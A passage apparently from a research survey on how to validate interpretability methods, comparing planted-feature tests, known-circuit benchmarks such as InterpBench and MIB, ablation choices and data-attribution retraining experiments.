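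Without the random ranking, the rank correlation between the first column of scores and the planted results was 0.52 for inserted words, −0.12 for inserted sentences and 0.60 for replaced words. When only one class contained planted words, the correlations were 0.68, 0.54 and 0.64. The two kinds of test therefore agreed moderately in most cases, but six methods are too few to rule out chance. The tests also used different models, because planting an answer requires training a new one.

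Both kinds of test easily separate real methods from random rankings. They differ on which real method is best, and so do the planted tests among themselves. Occlusion found every inserted word but came last on replaced words. A single inserted word is the only evidence for the label, so removing it has a large effect. The replacements affected 27% of the words on average, and occlusion does poorly when other words provide the same evidence as the one removed. Natural text often repeats evidence in this way, so perfect scores on inserted words may be a poor guide to performance on ordinary reviews.

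Tests on known circuits and faithfulness scores agree to some extent about which circuit-finding methods are better. EAP-IG did better than EAP on InterpBench's known circuits, and a version of it had the best average result in MIB, which scores circuits by faithfulness. For individual circuits, agreement depends heavily on the value that replaces the ablated activations. When Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit of one InterpBench model with edited versions, resampling misranked 1.1% of the pairs and zero ablation misranked 71.7%. The edited circuits that zero ablation wrongly preferred matched the model's answers less often than the known circuit did, by an average of 61 percentage points.

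This result is weaker evidence for resampling than it seems, because InterpBench uses resampling to train the circuit into the model. A benchmark trained with zero ablation might favour zero ablation.

Jiao and colleagues followed up their planted tasks by removing highly ranked training examples and retraining. Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made the models safer, and removing the texts that attribution methods ranked highest for a fact changed the models' factual predictions. The safety experiment tested only LESS, so it supports using attribution to filter data but can't show whether planted answers and retraining would rank attribution methods in the same order.

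Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it on a real model, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. The planted feature should resemble the suspected fault as closely as possible. A planted watermark is suitable if the concern is that the model relies on a hospital's watermark, but a concern about writing style requires a change spread across the whole text.
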